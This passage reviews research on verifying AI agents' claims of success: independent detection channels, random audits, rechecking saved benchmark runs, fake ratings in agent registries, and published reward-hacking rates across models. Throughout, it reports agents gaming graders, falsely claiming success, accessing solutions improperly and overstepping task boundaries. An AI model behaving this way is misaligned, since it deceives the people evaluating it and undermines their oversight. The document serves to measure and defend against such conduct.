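Su calculates how much several imperfect channels catch together. If channel k catches a false claim with probability sₖ, and the channels are independent, the share of false claims that gets past all K of them is

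(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − s_K).

If each of K channels independently catches a share s of false claims, the share that all of them miss is (1 − s)^K. With s = 0.6, one channel misses 40% of false claims, two together miss 16% and three together miss 6.4%.

If all three channels fail on the same claims, the second and third add nothing, and 40% survive. Partial overlap also weakens the check. Suppose a fifth of the false claims escape every channel, and each channel independently catches 75% of the rest. Each channel still catches 60% overall, but 21% of false claims get past all three, and adding more such channels can never bring that below 20%. Several language models reading the same log probably miss many of the same false claims, since Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones. A software test, a customer's confirmation and a payment record are more likely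 to fail for different reasons.

The formula limits how many false claims survive, but how far to trust an accepted claim also depends on how often the agent fails. Su therefore goes too far in presenting the formula as a limit on the gaming rate, meaning the share of claimed successes that are false. Suppose an agent succeeds on 10% of its tasks and claims success on all of them. Three channels let through 6.4% of its false claims, or about 6 per 100 tasks, alongside 10 true ones, so 37% of the accepted claims are false. If the agent instead succeeds on 60% of its tasks, the figure is 4%.

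The theorem also assumes that getting caught costs the agent at least as much as it hoped to gain. If the penalty only cancels the gain, the agent still loses nothing by trying. Let S be the combined chance of detection. A false claim pays on average if

(1 − S) × gain > S × net loss when caught.

With one channel, the probability S of catching a false claim is 0.6, and a net loss above two thirds of the gain is enough to deter false claims. With three independent channels, S rises to 0.936, and a net loss of 7% of the gain is enough. Su treats the detection rates as fixed and acknowledges that the channels are not independent if the agent can influence which one checks its work.

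An evaluator can estimate s by testing a channel on results already known to be false. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* for a small language model that judges a run from its record without seeing the outcome. On customer-service tasks, its false-pass rate (the share of failed runs it accepts) was 17.3% with a generic checklist and 11.5% with one fitted to runs whose outcomes were known, a difference of only three runs. The agent had not been trained to fool this judge, and the judge would probably miss more failures from one that had.

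### Random audits

Running every channel on every claim is expensive. Su proposes choosing the channels that most reduce log(1 − s) per dollar, but picking them one at a time can waste the budget. Suppose an evaluator has $5 per claim and can buy a $1 test that catches 60% of false claims or a $5 review that catches 95%. The test reduces log(1 − s) more per dollar, so the evaluator buys it first and can't then afford the review, and 40% of false claims survive instead of 5%. An evaluator with few channels can avoid this by comparing every affordable combination.

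Su also recommends choosing at random which claims to audit. If an evaluator audits only jobs worth more than $100, an agent can safely misreport the smaller ones. Under random audits, the agent has to decide whether to misreport before it knows which claims the evaluator will check.

The less often an evaluator audits claims, the larger the penalty for false ones must be. If an evaluator audits 10% of claims and catches 90% of the false ones it examines, a false claim has a 9% chance of being caught. To deter false claims, the net loss from being caught must then be about ten times the gain from going undetected. Auditing half of all claims reduces this to about 1.2 times.

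Random audits also measure how common false claims are. If 10 of 200 randomly chosen claims prove false, the true rate is plausibly between 3% and 9%. Auditing only suspicious claims may catch more false ones, but it can't be used to estimate the overall rate. Su suggests giving the random sample to a stronger verifier, such as a person or an executable test, and reporting the gaming rate separately for each kind of evidence.

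### Su's simulation and experiment

Su tested these ideas in a simulation and, separately, with real language models. The simulated agent was a set of formulas that determined its effort, success and false claims. Each arrangement ran 20 times on 3,000 tasks.

| Arrangement | Verified success | Gaming rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt, no bonus | 54.4% | 0.333 |
| Bonus for claimed success | 54.7% | 0.333 |
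| Bonus for verified success | 63.2% | 0.148 |
| Full system | 81.1% | 0.115 |
| Full system without verification | 81.0% | 0.137 |

The full system also reviewed the agent's performance, adjusted its permissions and assigned tasks to suitable models. Rewarding unverified claims barely changed the agent's work.

Verification explains only a small part of the fall in the gaming rate from 0.333 to 0.115. Without it, the full system's rate rose only to 0.137. The rate fell mainly because the agent failed on 19% of tasks instead of 46%, so it had fewer failures to misreport. Su had also programmed the agent to make fewer false claims under stronger verification, so the simulation can't show that real models would respond this way.

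The experiment used two real models and 60 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and answering questions about documents. Each task ran under four conditions, for 240 runs. In half the runs, the model was told that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. Separately, half the runs used a small model with one attempt, while the other half sent the more valuable tasks to a larger model and allowed a retry after a failed check.

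The persuasive text had no detectable effect on the small model's success, and with the added resources success was 100% with or without it. Under the neutral prompt, those resources raised success on the scheduling tasks from 60% to 100%, though the overall cost was 4.8 times as high.

The experiment provides little evidence about gaming, because only one of the 240 runs ended in a false claim of success. The tasks were short, and a program checked every answer. Su expects false claims to matter more in longer work where agents control their own reporting.

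### Rechecking saved runs

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, looked for unearned results in longer tasks that benchmarks had already scored. They accepted a recorded pass only if it cleared four checks:

- Competence: the benchmark's own grader confirms the pass when run again on the saved output.
- Reward hacking: the values in the answer can be traced to commands the agent ran or material it read.
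- Deception: the agent's final message contains no serious claim of success that the new grading disproves.
- Reliability: five runs of the same task all end in the same band, which is pass, partial or fail.

The first three checks use only saved records, while the fourth needs repeated runs. Language models help label the evidence, but fixed rules determine the verdict. The researchers applied the checks to Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, with five agents on each.

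| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Cleared competence and reliability | 34 | 90 |
| Cleared all four checks | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

Most of the rejected passes were not cases of cheating. Of the 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam, 23 failed under the new grading, and 10 more came from tasks whose grader couldn't be run again. The reward-hacking check flagged 22, the deception check rejected 7, and 20 changed band across the repeated runs. Some passes failed more than one check.

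The reliability check is strict because all five runs have to agree. An honest agent that passes a task 90% of the time would fail the check 41% of the time. The check can also pass an agent that fails every time, since it compares the repeated runs only with one another. For one of the 19 accepted passes, the benchmark had recorded a full success, but all five repeats scored zero.

Sediqin and colleagues examined by hand all 63 runs that the reward-hacking check had flagged for two of the agents, and agreed with every verdict. They also planted correct answers in runs that the check had cleared. It flagged 36 of the 38 runs in which the planted value had no source, but only 2 of the 45 in which code run by the agent had written the value. The check can therefore miss an invented answer when a program outputs it.

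It may also flag an answer that the model remembered or worked out in its reasoning without running any code. The researchers call a result "gamed" when they find no traceable computation, whatever the agent intended. On tasks that required a computation, a missing trace is a good reason to review the result, but it doesn't prove dishonesty.

Newer models did better on some checks. On 97 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, confirmed false claims of success fell from 55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 4 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. An average of the checks would hide how differently Claude Opus 5.5 did on two of them. It was flagged for reward hacking on only 6 of the 97 tasks, but 12 of its 20 recorded passes changed band in the repeated-run test.

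Su's formula doesn't apply to these four checks, because they test for different faults and the deception check depends on the new grading. Rerunning the grader can't expose a loophole in it, because a grader that gives full credit for an empty answer will do so again. Hidden tests or a differently designed grader are more likely to catch the loophole.

### Ratings from suspected fake accounts

Reputation systems also need to check that raters have dealt with the agents they rate. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined agent registries built on the ERC-8004 standard on three blockchains, using data up to May 13, 2026. The standard prevents owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by using another account. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task.

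The researchers flagged raters as suspicious if the money that first funded their accounts could be traced to a common source. They then removed those raters' feedback and recalculated each agent's average.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Share from suspected fake accounts | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
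| Median change for affected agents with ratings left | −11.0 points | +9.1 points | +0.2 points |

The inflation on Ethereum was greatest among agents with a valid registration file that listed a service. Among the 144 affected agents in this group that still had other ratings, removing the suspicious feedback lowered the median reputation by 15.9 points. Customers are probably most likely to consider agents in this group, so inflating their ratings could do more harm than inflating those of inactive accounts.

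The figures depend on how well shared funding identifies fake accounts. Shared funding is a sign of common control but not proof, because one company may fund accounts for many separate users. The point changes are also only a rough guide, because the registries mix scales. Some raters use 0 to 5, others use 0 to 100, and some enter an agent's revenue in dollars. On BNB Smart Chain, the suspicious ratings typically lowered reputations, so they can't all come from owners trying to promote their own agents.

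Attaching evidence to a rating doesn't help if nobody checks the evidence. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings that declared a payment came from suspected fake accounts, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. The declared payment is an optional entry in a file that the registry never verifies. ERC-8004 includes a separate registry for independent checks of agents' work, but the researchers found no such registry operating on the three blockchains.

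Submitting a rating cost a median of $0.055 on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. The study recommends linking each rating to a verified payment or task, limiting the combined influence of accounts funded by the same source, and replacing the average with a median or trimmed mean. A single extreme value can move an average to almost any level, whereas controlling a median takes about half of the ratings.

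### Current rates of reward hacking

In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how often models exploit loopholes. The tracker's reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
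| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, the plausible range runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact place among the better models is uncertain. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large for this imprecision to explain.

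The tracker measures how often a model takes a shortcut in Gray Swan's scenarios, not how often it cheats in ordinary work. A model that exploits 62.8% of the loopholes it meets will cheat on about 0.6% of its tasks if only 1% of them contain a loophole. A model that exploits only 4.1% of loopholes will cheat on about 0.8% of its tasks if a fifth of them contain one. Removing loopholes can therefore matter as much as choosing a better-behaved model. Gray Swan's definition also covers crossing boundaries, such as deleting files that another team still needs, so the rate doesn't only measure inflated scores.

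The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards institute, searched its own past evaluations for cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes two kinds: finding improper access to a solution, and satisfying the automatic grader without doing the intended task. It reports the share of all logs in which cheating led to a successful result.

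| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | Share of logs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security) | Access to solutions | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Access to solutions | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Gaming the grader | 0.2% |
| CAISI's internal CVE-Bench (security) | Gaming the grader | 4.8% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with Gray Swan's, because CAISI counted only successful cheating and included runs on tasks that may have had no loophole. Even if only a small share of runs involve successful cheating, they can make up a large share of the successes. If 20% of all runs succeed and 4.8% of all runs succeed by cheating, cheating accounts for 24% of the successes.

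Measured rates of cheating also depend on the detector. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, used a language model as a monitor to search the records of agents' runs for actions that broke the rules or went beyond the task's scope. The institute treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating, but that holds only if false alarms are rare. If agents cheat in 1% of runs, and a monitor catches 70% of those cases but also flags 2% of honest runs, the measured rate would be 2.7%, nearly three times the true one. The institute revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms.

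Task difficulty may matter too. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck or blocked from easier paths. A cheating rate measured on easy tasks may therefore understate the problem on hard ones.

Hamin and Edelman recommend reviewing evaluation records for cheating, closing loopholes in the tasks and stating clearly in the prompt what agents may do. They also want evaluators using the same benchmark to agree on these rules. Otherwise one evaluator may count an internet search as cheating while another allows it, and the same behaviour will produce different cheating rates.
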